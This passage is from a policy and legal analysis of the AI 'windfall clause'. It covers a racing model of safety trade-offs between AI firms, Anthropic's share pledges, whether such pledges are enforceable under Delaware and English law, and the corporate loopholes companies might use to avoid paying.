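| Donation enmity (d) | How bad it is for a firm if the prize goes to good causes, on the same scale as enmity | From 0 to 1 |

Each firm's score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. A firm gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 − e if a rival does. Every firm gets 0 if there is a disaster.

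Suppose the firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can still win by choosing safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, winning this way is worth just under s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up will accept defeat if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if its lead is at least e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the chance of disaster in the main example is 23%.

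A pledge changes this in two ways. First, it lowers the value of the prize to the winner from 1 to 1 − τd, because part of the prize goes to causes that the winner values less than its own profits. This does not make anyone more careful, since the pledge reduces the value of winning and losing by the same factor.

Second, a firm has less to lose if a rival wins, because part of the rival's prize will go to causes the loser also partly values. This in effect lowers enmity from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd). The runner-up then has less reason to cut corners, so the leader can be safer without losing its lead.

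Applying the equations of Bova and colleagues to the main example, with a donation enmity of 0.2, gives these results:

| Pledged share | Value of the prize to the winner | Effective enmity | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.46 | 21% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.28 | 13% | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

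Small pledges do little to reduce the risk. Under the formula in the 2020 report, a company with profits of 2% of gross world product would give away about a tenth of those profits. In this example, a pledge of that size lowers the chance of disaster by only two percentage points. Bova and colleagues emphasize the result of complete safety, but it requires firms to pledge the whole prize before they know who is ahead.

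### When firms join and when they leave

Before firms know who is ahead, each one compares its expected payoff with and without the clause. In the main example, they gain from pledging everything if their donation enmity is below about 0.42. This limit rises when the race is more dangerous because there are more firms, their capabilities are closer together or they dislike each other more. With five firms instead of two, the chance of disaster without a clause is 45% and the limit is 0.67. Since enmity is 0.5, firms with donation enmity between 0.5 and 0.67 would sign even though they would rather see a rival keep the prize than give it to the good causes.

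Bova and colleagues also conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. For example, without a clause, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 would choose safety of 0.6 and expect a payoff of 0.6. If donation enmity is 0.2, a pledge of about 45% is enough to make the race completely safe and raises the leader's payoff to 0.91, so the leader would sign even after learning it was ahead.

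But a leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more is already completely safe, so a pledge costs it money and gives it nothing. In the main example, the leader is this far ahead 56% of the time. If both firms had pledged everything beforehand, with a donation enmity of 0.2, the leader would be better off without the clause 64% of the time. The equations of Bova and colleagues show that a leader far enough ahead would prefer no pledge to a strong one. This contradicts their statement that a leader would want to weaken a strong pledge but would still prefer it to having none. The leader's preference matters because the leader is the firm that will have to pay.

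The model also suggests a different account of the timing problem. In the model, a firm's decision to sign does not depend on how likely transformative AI is, because a low probability shrinks the costs and benefits of the clause equally. A firm becomes unwilling when it learns that it has a comfortable lead. If that is right, the time to sign is before any firm has such a lead, even if all of them already expect a windfall.

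### What the model assumes

The clause takes effect only when every competitor has signed. This stops firms from benefiting from a safer race without pledging, but it also lets any one firm block the clause by refusing to sign. A partial precedent is the "5 percent club" of the 1960s and 1970s, an informal group of leading American firms that gave 5% of their pre-tax earnings to charity, though their giving did not depend on every rival joining.

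The result also depends on firms valuing the donations. A company that cared only about its own profits would think that giving the prize away was as bad as a disaster (d = 1). A pledge would then make its own prize smaller but would not reduce enmity, so the race would be no safer. The firms would therefore need to agree on causes they all cared about.

Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner pays. They examine whether firms would abandon the pledge during the race, but not whether the winner would refuse to pay afterwards, when the danger had passed and it no longer benefited from the pledge. They acknowledge that this is the largest concern about credibility and suggest that firms have a strong incentive to find ways to bind themselves.

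Finally, in the model only one firm can win, a disaster is equally bad for every firm, and no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster. If AI companies could get rich safely, or if several could win at once, the clause would do less to make them careful. The model is good evidence that a large pledge could reduce the pressure to cut corners, but we can't use it to estimate how much an actual windfall clause would.

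### What companies and founders have promised instead

OpenAI's profit cap was an earlier attempt to share an AI windfall, but the company dropped it in 2025. The largest promises now come from Anthropic, though none is a windfall clause.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows a contribution of 846.8 million shares, which Canelakes valued at about $74 billion on 23 November.

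This is far more than a windfall clause would require today. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which works out to a profit of about $1.8 billion for the quarter. Under the formula in the 2020 report, a company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed $126 billion.

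The fund's potential growth depends on how Anthropic defines the steps. If each step requires a 50% rise over the one before, a tenfold increase in the company's value would trigger five steps and bring the total to 15% of the shares. If each step requires a rise equal to half the original baseline, the same increase would trigger eighteen steps and bring the total to 41%. Anthropic has said it will publish more about the milestones and the fund's governance.

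Anthropic controls and wholly owns the fund, whereas a windfall clause would give a separate distributor a right to the money. The additional 2% steps are at the board's discretion, and the company has not announced a timetable for giving money away. The fund's purpose is also broad. Anthropic mentions large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to specific groups, such as workers who lose out to AI.

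About half of Anthropic's staff have also joined a program to pledge shares to charity. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer ones. Canelakes cites estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring in roughly $53 billion in matching shares at a share price of $95. The pledges show that many AI workers care about giving, but not that they would accept lower pay from a company that gave.

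Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) bases its estimate on the last private share price. At the November listing price, the pledge was worth $112 billion. But the filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

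Anthropic says these promises together will dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good, as quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). The founders' shares make up more than a third of that at the listing price.

These promises only partly fit the theory that companies become less generous as a windfall approaches. The founders made their pledge when they started the company, as the theory would predict, but the company created its fund weeks before a listing that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. However, it has not given an outsider a claim on future profits, so companies' willingness to make binding commitments may fall faster than their willingness to give.

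It will take time to see whether the founders keep their pledge, because they cannot sell some of their shares until as late as November 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, expects AI's new donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones did, but he told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

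## Is a windfall pledge legally binding, and what could a court order if it were broken?

A carefully drafted windfall clause would probably bind the company that signed it, at least in the United States and England. The remedy would depend mostly on when the company broke its promise. If it had already reported windfall profits, the distributor could claim an easily calculated sum, but if it had sold its AI business years before any windfall, the distributor would have to estimate the value of profits that might never have come. No court has ruled on a windfall clause, so the evidence comes from cases about other promises, mainly charitable gifts and company takeovers.

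### Can directors promise away a windfall?

Directors' duties to shareholders seem to rule out giving very large sums to people with no stake in the company. Delaware's law matters most in the United States because more major corporations are incorporated there than in any other state. It lets companies give to charity, but directors must do so for the company's benefit.

Courts review such decisions under the business judgment rule. If directors had no personal stake in a decision and were not grossly careless, a judge will not overrule them for choosing badly. One reason for the rule is that a reasonable risk can look foolish in hindsight. Courts also count goodwill as a benefit, even if nobody can measure it.

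A corporate gift must also be reasonable. In *Theodora Holding Corporation v. Henderson*, as summarized by Lexplug, the court upheld a company's donation to a foundation that its majority stockholder controlled, using the limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts as a guide to what was reasonable. That limit, 10% of taxable income in 2020, is an awkward guide for a young AI company with no taxable income, because it would allow no gift.

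The closest Delaware case is *Sullivan v. Hammer*, about a gift by the oil company Occidental to a museum. The parties disagreed about whether the gift was 7% of the company's net income or between 15% and 17%. The court found the gift reasonable without deciding who was right, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. But the judge was deciding whether to approve a settlement of the shareholders' lawsuit, so the judge only had to assess how likely the shareholders were to win. Occidental also stood to gain more directly than a windfall signatory would. According to Casebriefs' *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the museum was next to the company's premises and would help promote its business. The case shows that 10% is not a strict limit, but it is weak support for giving away far more.

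O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge a windfall pledge by its expected cost on the day the company signs it, even though the payments could later exceed 10% of the company's profits. For a company with a 1% chance of a windfall in 2060, the expected cost of the whole pledge was about $1 billion. If the windfall came, the payments could be hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

They compare this to stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares at a fixed price. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted options to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. When he used them in 2012 and 2013, they were worth more than $5.3 billion before tax. The options were probably reasonable when the company granted them, even though nobody would have approved that amount as a year's pay.

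The comparison with options is right about timing, but options are easier to justify on business grounds. Options reward employees for making the company more valuable, while directors who sign a windfall clause have to rely on uncertain benefits to recruitment, reputation and political relations. The directors also have to sign early, while the expected cost is still small. They should not have jobs at the distributor, because Delaware courts have found that a nonprofit's employee is not independent of its major donors.

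Shareholders who waited for the windfall before suing would probably be too late. Delaware courts usually allow three years for a claim that directors broke their duties, counted from the original decision. In *Kahn v. Seaboard Corp.*, shareholders sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986, arguing that each payment under it was a new wrong. The court disagreed because the contract already required the payments. A court would also hesitate to stop payments to an innocent distributor, because it has to consider harm to third parties.

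English law gives directors more freedom to make gifts. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a post by a law student, explains that directors need only do what they honestly believe will make the company succeed. A court would step in only if they acted in bad faith or made a decision that no reasonable director could have made. The question of whether directors may make gifts also matters less for a public benefit corporation such as OpenAI, whose directors must consider more than shareholders' returns.

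### When does a promise become a contract?

Courts generally enforce bargains more readily than promises of gifts. In a bargain, each side gives or promises something of value, which lawyers call consideration. In return for the pledge, a distributor could promise to publicize the company's giving and set up the programmes that will spend the money. English courts do not ask whether the exchange was fair, so even a small payment would be enough.

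If the distributor promised nothing in return, American law might still enforce the pledge through promissory estoppel, which makes a promise binding if the person who made it should have expected others to rely on it, they did rely on it, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, treats promises to charities as binding even without proof that anyone relied on them. In one of its examples, a man promises a university $100,000 in five yearly instalments and dies after paying two, and his estate owes the rest.

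California and New York still require some actual reliance on the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up a distributor or persuading other companies to sign would be enough. But the Restatement also lets a court limit the remedy "as justice requires", so the court might order the company to repay only what the distributor had spent on its preparations, which would be a tiny part of a windfall.

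In England, promissory estoppel cannot support a claim by itself. A company can make a gift binding by signing a deed, a formal document that needs no consideration, but a court will not order specific performance of a deed if the company received nothing in return. A pledge that puts duties on both sides is therefore safer in both countries. The distributor also has to be independent enough to sue. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, for example, could hardly sue its owner.

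British competition law creates another risk if several AI companies sign. It bans agreements and looser coordination that distort competition. Such agreements are void, and companies that break the rules can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. *England & Wales & Windfalls* says a regulator is unlikely to object to windfall clauses, but advises companies not to publicize their promises loudly or urge rivals to make them.

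A company that followed that advice would lose much of the goodwill it hoped to gain by signing. The advice also conflicts with the racing model of Bova and colleagues, in which every competitor has to join. Asking the regulator for its free, non-binding opinion first seems a better precaution.

### Why the usual remedies might fail

English courts normally award damages for a broken contract, which are meant to put the injured party in the position it would have been in if the other side had kept the contract. The law student's main objection to the windfall clause is that these damages could be far too small.

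When a loss depends on something that might never have happened, the court estimates how likely it was, ignoring chances that amount to no more than "remote speculation". The loss must also be of a kind that both sides could have foreseen, when they signed, as "not unlikely" to result from a breach. A judge might find the idea that a company would soon earn more than 1% of gross world product absurd until the year it happened. Most of the evidence that this was plausible would be inside the company, whose managers could avoid writing it down.

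The distributor would do better with specific performance, a court order to do what the contract says. English courts refuse it if money would be adequate compensation, and they may well decide that it would be for a broken promise to pay money. They also refuse it if it would force the company to break a contract with someone who acted in good faith. If a signatory sold its most promising AI system to a non-signatory that did not know the sale broke the windfall clause, the buyer could keep the system and the distributor would have to settle for damages.

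One of several suggested repairs is for the contract to send disputes about the chance of a windfall to a panel of experts, whose valuations English courts rarely overturn. But the company would want sceptics on the panel, and experts disagree widely about the future of AI. The company would also know more about its own prospects than the panel did, so it could break the contract when the panel was likely to undervalue that chance.

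Another suggestion is to state in the contract that a windfall is a realistic expectation and not remote speculation, so that the company could not argue otherwise in court. The author thinks a judge would probably strike this out as a penalty, a term that punishes a breach out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. That may be too pessimistic because, as the author acknowledges, most cases on penalties concern terms that fix the sum to be paid after a breach, whereas this one leaves the sum to the court.

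The larger difficulty is that the directors justify the promise to shareholders by saying that a windfall is very unlikely, so signing a statement that it is realistic to expect one would undermine them. The contract could more consistently state that a windfall is improbable but that the chance of one has real value, and perhaps include an agreed method for estimating that value.

The contract could also make specific performance the main remedy. English judges would probably not feel bound by that term, though it might discourage a breach. A more useful term would require the company to tell the distributor before selling or licensing important technology. The distributor could then ask a court to stop the deal before it was completed.

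This analysis is by a student who set the project aside in 2023 and recommended getting an experienced barrister's opinion. It considers remedies only under English law, and the student suggests that companies look for a more suitable legal system. Delaware law is an obvious comparison.

### If the company breaks its promise before a windfall

Delaware courts already estimate the value of uncertain future payments, often in disputes about earnouts, which are extra sums that the buyer of a company promises to pay if the business reaches certain targets after the sale.

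In 2018 the drug company Alexion bought Syntimmune, which was developing an antibody treatment. According to Vice Chancellor Zurn's 2024 Chancery Court opinion, Alexion agreed to pay $400 million immediately and up to $800 million more as the treatment passed eight milestones. Alexion ended the programme in 2021. The court found that Alexion had not made the efforts it had promised. In 2025 it based damages on the chance that the treatment would otherwise have reached each remaining milestone (*Chancery Court Applies Conditional Probability to Calculate Damages in Earnout Dispute*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025).

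This is close to what the distributor of a windfall would need. If a signatory had a 10% chance of the $5 trillion windfall in 2060, its promise was worth $10.8 billion in 2019, on the corrected estimate. A court using the Alexion method might award about that much if the company had wrongfully made the windfall impossible in 2019. It would award $1.08 billion if it put the chance at 1%, and nothing if it considered the windfall too remote and speculative.

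But the judge in the Alexion case had much better evidence than a distributor would have. Drug companies routinely estimate how likely a treatment is to succeed. Goodwin (2025) notes that Alexion had modeled the chance at 30% for one disease and 34% for another before cutting both estimates to 10%. No company has earned 1% of gross world product, so there is no comparable record for that goal.

The buyer in an earnout has also usually promised to try to reach the targets. A windfall clause contains no promise to try to earn a windfall, so a company that gave up on advanced AI would owe nothing. The distributor could claim only if the company had broken some other term, such as a ban on selling its AI systems without notice.

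A recent Delaware case suggests that it is risky to rely on the general duty to perform a contract in good faith, which O'Keefe and colleagues mention as one protection against evasion. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in 2019 and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots met ten targets. The robots met none of them, and Auris's former shareholders sued.

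One earnout target required a particular kind of regulatory clearance for a robot, but the regulator later required a different route to approval. The trial judge used the implied duty of good faith to treat the two routes as equivalent. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed this part of the ruling (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*). Courts can use implied good faith to fill a gap left by a truly unforeseen event, but this change was foreseeable, and the sellers should have dealt with it in the contract. People have been publishing lists of ways to evade a windfall clause since 2020, so a distributor would struggle to argue that any of those was unforeseen. English courts are even less willing to find a duty of good faith that the contract does not state.

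The rest of the judgment is more encouraging. Johnson & Johnson had promised to treat the robots as it normally treated its own priority products, and the court enforced that promise. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Auris's former shareholders, reports a final judgment of about $811 million. Courts will enforce large conditional payments against a powerful company if the contract specifies what the company must do. But the sum due in the windfall example is about 600 times larger, and the Auris shareholders had sold their company in return for Johnson & Johnson's promise.

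Delaware law may also give the distributor a better chance of blocking a sale. A court there can grant an injunction if money would not be fair compensation, including when any estimate of the loss would be speculative. Uncertainty about the size of the loss can therefore help the distributor get an injunction, even though it makes damages harder to win. The distributor would still have to show a reasonable fear of harm, and a very small chance of a windfall might not be enough.

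### If the company refuses to pay after a windfall

Once a company has reported windfall profits, the distributor can calculate the payment from the company's accounts. If the contract says that this amount is then due, the distributor can probably claim it as a debt.

In English law, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, a creditor can recover a whole debt without proving any loss, whereas a claim for damages depends on how much the injured party lost and whether the breach caused the loss. The law student rejected a debt claim because the size and likelihood of any payment would be too speculative, but that objection applies only before a windfall. The student accepts in the notes that a court is unlikely to be sceptical if the company has already made the profits.

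The Alexion case contains a similar contrast. The shareholders argued that the treatment had already passed its first milestone, for which the contract set a payment of $130 million. Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca's Alexion loses $130M to Syntimmune shareholders in post-merger payment suit* reports that the court awarded the full amount but reduced the payments for later milestones according to the odds of reaching them.

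A company might still be able to stop the debt from arising. In the UK Supreme Court case *King Crude Carriers SA and others v Ridgebury November LLC and others* (2025), buyers had agreed to purchase three ships and pay 10% deposits into special accounts. They broke the contract by failing to provide the documents needed to open the accounts, so they never paid. The sellers claimed the deposits as a debt, but the court held that no debt existed until its conditions were met, even though the buyers' own breach had prevented this. The sellers could claim only damages. The court assumed that the ships had risen in value, and the buyers argued that the sellers therefore had no loss to compensate.

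A badly written windfall clause would be open to the same trick. If no money were due until the company's auditor had certified its profits, the company could refuse to ask for a certificate, and the distributor would have to prove a loss rather than simply claim the debt. The clause should say that the debt arises from the profits and that the certificate affects only the date of payment. The law firm Mishcon de Reya recommends adding an express term that preserves the debt claim if the debtor prevents a condition from being met. In a windfall clause, that term would also need another way to calculate the amount, such as an independent auditor's estimate.

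The same approach would work less well if a company prevented the profits from arising at all. A contract could require the company to pay as if it had earned them, but someone would still have to decide how much it would have earned.

### When would breaking the promise pay?

Even a company that expected to lose in court might prefer to be sued. Efficient breach means breaking a contract because the expected cost of breaking it is lower than the cost of keeping it. For a company that owes a windfall payment, breach pays if:

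chance of losing × court award + legal costs and lost reputation < sum due

In this table, the company that earns $5 trillion and owes $488 billion for the year bears the legal costs and the damage to its reputation whether or not it wins.

| Award if the company loses | Legal costs and lost reputation | Breach pays if the chance of losing is |
|---|---|---|
| $488 billion | $10 billion | Below 98% |
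| $488 billion | $100 billion | Below 80% |
| $488 billion | $244 billion | Below 50% |
| $244 billion | $10 billion | Anything, even 100% |

The law student concludes that a rational company would usually choose to break the contract. That is convincing before the windfall, when a court might award much less than the promise was worth, but less convincing once the company has the profits. If it then had a 95% chance of losing in court, and would have to pay in full if it lost, breaking the contract would be profitable only if the company expected its other costs to be less than about $24 billion, or half a percent of its annual profits. A company that publicly broke a promise to the world could easily lose more than that in customers, staff and political support. The student admits that the comparison leaves these costs out.

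A company could gain by delaying payment even if it was certain to lose in court. The Syntimmune shareholders sued in 2020 and got their ruling on damages in 2025. Suppose a windfall case also took five years and the court added interest of 5% a year. The company would eventually pay $623 billion, but if it could earn 10% a year on the money in the meantime, that would be equivalent to paying $387 billion at the start. The delay would gain it about $101 billion. The contract should therefore set interest close to what the company earns on its capital.

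A court victory could also free the company from all future payments, not just one year's. If it expected to owe $488 billion every year, ending the promise would be worth about $4.9 trillion, using the 2020 report's discounting. A one-time reputational loss of $100 billion would then deter the company only if its chance of losing was about 98% or more, compared with 80% when one payment was at stake. A company that rich could spend far more on lawyers than the distributor could.

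Raising the award above the sum due would give the company more reason to keep its promise. If it had an 80% chance of losing in court and faced no other costs, it would keep the promise only if the award were at least $610 billion. But the further the contract went beyond the sum due, the more it would look like a penalty. Interest and the distributor's legal fees would be easier to defend, because they compensate for losses the breach causes.

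### Would a promise of shares be easier to enforce?

A promise to issue shares could give the distributor a better claim to specific performance. English courts often treat shares in a private company as unique because the injured party cannot buy them elsewhere. Money is then an inadequate substitute, so the court may order the company to issue the shares. If the company's shares trade on a stock exchange, the distributor could buy some there, so the contract would have to promise a special class of share that the distributor could not buy from anyone else.

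Under the default English rules, the directors need a majority of shareholders to approve issuing those shares. Three quarters must approve creating a new class of shares and agree to give up their right to buy new shares first. This would be simple for Google DeepMind, a British AI company whose only shareholder is Alphabet, but it could be impossible for a company whose investors opposed the clause. A Delaware company might have to amend its charter.

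The best time to arrange this is while the founders still own most of the company. They could create the special shares and give them to the distributor at signing, with dividends starting only when profits pass the windfall threshold. The distributor would then own its claim before any windfall, and the company would not need another shareholder vote to honour it.

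## How could a company avoid paying without openly breaking its pledge?

A company could avoid paying by arranging its business so that it never reports windfall profits. O'Keefe and colleagues consider three ways: moving profits to affiliated companies, paying the money out as dividends first, and selling the AI to a firm that has not signed. Careful drafting can block the first two. Their answer to the third works only if the sale price reflects the windfall, so a company could still escape by selling before it does. It could also split into several companies, or reinvest so heavily that it reports little profit.

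### Moving profits to affiliates

A signatory could let a subsidiary, parent or sibling company earn the windfall instead. Subsidiaries are the easiest of these routes to block, because accounting rules already require a parent to include the profits of its majority-owned subsidiaries in its own. The clause could also define the company's profits as its own plus those of every subsidiary, wherever they earn them. For many years, American companies deferred tax on foreign profits by keeping the money abroad, but this would not work against a clause that covers profits worldwide.

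A pledge is harder to apply to the signer's parent and sibling companies, because a subsidiary that signs alone cannot make its parent pay. Lenders have the same problem, since a subsidiary's guarantee of its parent's debts is harder to enforce than a parent's guarantee of its subsidiary's debts. The parent therefore has to sign. A pledge by Google DeepMind would be worth much less than one by its parent, Alphabet.

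Once the company owes money, American law also lets a court reverse a transfer the company made to keep assets from a creditor. A transfer to an affiliate can itself be evidence of that intent.

### Splitting the company

A signatory could split its business into separate companies and give each shareholder a proportional stake in all of them. The shareholders would own the same business as before, but each company would calculate its payment separately. A rule that adds up the profits of a parent and its subsidiaries would not prevent this, because the companies would have no parent.

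This saves money because the rates in the 2020 formula rise with a company's size. The table shows the effect of dividing up the $5 trillion company from the 2060 example, in which world output is $268 trillion.

| Number of equal companies | Profits of each | Each owes | Total owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 trillion | $488.12 billion | $488.12 billion |
| 2 | $2.5 trillion | $22.32 billion | $44.64 billion |
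| 5 | $1 trillion | $7.32 billion | $36.6 billion |
| 19 | $263 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

If the company split into five unrelated companies, together they would owe less than a tenth of what it would owe as a single company. Splitting into two would achieve nearly all of that saving, because each would be just below the windfall threshold of $2.68 trillion. Shareholders would gain even if the split reduced total profits by almost 9%.

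A split might cost more than that if AI does give one large firm an advantage. But the new companies could license the same AI system to each other and keep many of the benefits of size.

The contract could require the company's successors to add their profits together. A flat rate would also remove the incentive to split up, since 10% of total profits is the same amount however many companies earn them. But a flat rate would charge signatories from their first dollar of profit, so few companies would sign.

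### Paying dividends first

A company calculates its profits before paying dividends, so dividends do not reduce what it owes. But it might pay its shareholders so much that it could not pay the distributor.

Delaware law limits a company's ability to avoid a windfall payment by giving the money to shareholders as dividends. A company can normally pay dividends only out of its surplus, which is its assets minus its debts and stated capital. A binding windfall payment counts as a debt, so the company could not legally pay out the money needed for it. A narrow exception, known as nimble dividends, lets a company without a surplus pay dividends from its profits in the current or previous year. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring the company to make its windfall payment before paying dividends.

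If the debt arose only at the end of the year, the company could pay large dividends before then and leave too little to cover it. A company that earned trillions every year could make up the shortfall from its next profits, but one with a single exceptional year might be unable to. To prevent this, the contract could require the company to set money aside each quarter.

### Selling the AI

Selling the AI arguably wouldn't help a company avoid paying, because the proceeds would count as profit. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion, and the clause would take $2 trillion of that and leave $1 trillion for shareholders. If the company sold the AI for $3 trillion, the clause would still take $2 trillion. At any lower price, shareholders would be worse off than if the company had kept the AI, so directors who accepted it would be failing in their duty to shareholders.

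Under the 2020 formula, a late sale could be even worse for shareholders. Profits of $5 trillion a year forever are worth about $50 trillion at a 10% discount rate. A company that received that much in one year would owe about a third of it, whereas it would owe a tenth of each year's profits if it kept the business. It could reduce the bill by taking the price in instalments, though few buyers could afford it.

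But the argument fails for an early sale. Take the company that had a 1% chance in 2019 of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. At a 10% discount rate, that chance was worth about $11 billion to a buyer that had not signed. It was worth only about $10 billion to the signatory's shareholders, because the promise to the distributor had an expected cost of $1.08 billion. A sale at $10.5 billion would benefit both companies. The signatory would owe nothing on the sale, because payments then began at profits of about $86 billion, far above the sale price. If the business succeeded, the distributor would lose $488 billion a year.

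This works without anyone lying about the value of the business, because the price is fair on the day of the sale. The two companies share the $1.08 billion that would have belonged to the distributor.

A company could gain much more from avoiding its pledge if it knows more than outsiders do. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post by the law student who studied the clause under English law, gives the example of a majority shareholder who believes that one business unit has an 80% chance of producing a windfall soon, when few others know this. The shareholder makes the company sell the unit to a buyer that hasn't signed the clause, in return for shares in the buyer. The company then distributes those shares to its own shareholders, who would receive much of the windfall through the buyer.

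To undo this deal, the distributor would have to prove that the unit was valuable enough to trigger the clause, that the signatory had broken its obligations deliberately or carelessly, and that the buyer had acted in bad faith. English courts can reverse a sale meant to cheat creditors, but only if the seller received significantly less than what it sold was worth. They can also disregard a sham company set up to avoid an obligation. Neither rule would help the distributor much if the buyer was a real company that had paid a plausible price.

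Some owners might sell even if the sale was a bad deal for the company, because managers and shareholders might want cash now. A buyer that cared more about the distant future, such as a national government, might offer a very large sum.

Licensing its AI to another company could let a signatory avoid payment, just as selling it could. A signatory with no other profits could give a non-signatory exclusive use of its AI for $100 billion a year. The signatory would owe nothing in 2026, because payments begin at profits of $126 billion, while the other company might earn trillions.

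The simplest fix is to require any buyer to take on the pledge. The buyer in the 2019 example would then value the business at $10 billion too, and the gain from selling would disappear. AI companies would resist a rule that covered every deal, but it could apply only to sales of their most important technology and to exclusive licences, so ordinary customers would not have to take on the pledge.

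The post also considers giving the distributor part ownership of the technology through a trust, so that the distributor's rights would survive a sale. It would be hard to prove which system the trust covered, since an AI system that eventually earned a windfall might have descended from many earlier ones.

### Reinvesting the profits

A company could also keep its profits low by spending more. If the company in the 2060 example spent another $2.32 trillion on research, its reported profits would fall from $5 trillion to $2.68 trillion and its payment from $488 billion to $24 billion. Its shareholders would receive less cash, but their shares might rise in value. Spending on data centres would lower profits more slowly, because accountants spread that cost over several years.

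Reinvesting profits in research is harder to forbid than a sham transfer, because a growing AI company ought to do research. O'Keefe and colleagues want signatories to be able to reinvest without punishment, and they leave the accounting rules for later work. Successful investment would also lead to larger payments eventually. But the distributor loses if the company wastes the money or never stops reinvesting, and even when the investment succeeds, the people who need help have to wait. At a 10% discount rate, $488 billion paid ten years late is worth only $188 billion.

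A company could also reduce its profits by paying founders who work there enormous salaries in place of dividends. A rule against unreasonable spending would catch extreme cases, but the distributor would have to argue about what was reasonable with people who knew the business far better.

A distributor that owned shares would avoid many of these disputes. If it held a tenth of the company, it would receive a tenth of each new company in a split and a tenth of any shares that the company received for its AI and passed on to shareholders. It would also benefit when reinvestment raised the share price. The contract would have to guarantee the distributor the same treatment as other shareholders. The distributor could still lose out if the company overpaid its managers or sold the AI too cheaply.

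### Could any contract withstand the search for loopholes?

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike doubted that anyone could write a contract strong enough to hold a company to its pledge. O'Keefe published Leike's 2020 critique as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (Cullen, 2022). Leike argued that a signatory with profits of $11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for that year alone. But lawyers would have to draft the clause before the windfall, when even $10 million would be a remarkably large budget, and it would have to withstand an opponent with a million times as much at stake.

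Leike said these numbers were made up. Under the 2020 formula, a company with profits of $11 trillion in 2026 would owe about $2 trillion, so the ratio for one year would be 200,000 to one. But a company that escaped the pledge permanently could save about ten times as much, raising the ratio to two million to one.

He looked for cases where one side had outspent the other by a million to one and found none that came close. American states sued the large tobacco companies over the costs of smoking, and the companies settled for $206 billion over 25 years. The states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion. At a million to one, the companies would have spent about $8,000.

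His other example was the McLibel case. In 1990 McDonald's sued two people for libel over leaflets that accused it of destroying rainforests and mistreating animals, among other things. The defendants were a part-time bar worker who earned at most £65 a week and an unemployed postal worker. They could not get legal aid, so they represented themselves, and they could not afford plane tickets for some of their witnesses. They spent about £30,000 over ten years, while McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars. Even this was a ratio of less than a thousand to one. The defendants lost and had to pay £40,000, though the judge upheld some of their claims, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the trial had been unfair.

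Leike concluded that there is no evidence the legal system could cope with a much larger imbalance. That is fair, but his precedents compare what each side spent on a case, while his ratio compares the cost of drafting a contract with the money at stake years later. The distributor could spend more than the original $10 million. The AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that the people due to receive the windfall would also have reason to spend enormous sums, if they could raise the money. The states in the tobacco case paid their lawyers partly through incentive fees. A distributor owed $488 billion could offer its lawyers 1% of the award, almost $5 billion.

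In a comment on the post, Brad West replied that extra legal spending has diminishing returns. He argued that once a company has hired excellent lawyers and examined all the evidence, the result depends mostly on the facts and the judge. This is convincing about a trial, but less so about the years before it, when a company can keep paying people to look for ways around the clause and needs to find only one that works.

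Paolo Bova, who also worked on the racing model, suggested that an economy with such large windfalls would contain other rich actors, including governments that could help enforce the clause. He was unsure whether they would make it a priority.

Cullen O'Keefe was "not very sold on this critique" either. A single distributor would have much more reason to sue than millions of people who were each owed a little, and the company could agree in advance to pay the distributor's legal fees. The contract could also borrow terms from loan agreements, such as rules on the company's accounts and where it is legally based. But the promise to pay legal fees might help only after the distributor had won, so the distributor would need money during the case. It could save some of the small payments the company makes before any windfall.

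O'Keefe preferred to protect the promise by turning the right to windfall payments into a security that investors could buy and sell. Investors who owned part of it would have a reason to help enforce the promise. Some states created financial products from their tobacco payments, though they did so to protect themselves against the risk of not being paid. But if the windfall came, investors would receive the payments on any part of the claim that the distributor had sold. It would make sense to sell a small part to gain wealthy allies, but selling most of it would defeat the purpose of the clause.

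### Would AI that obeys the law help?

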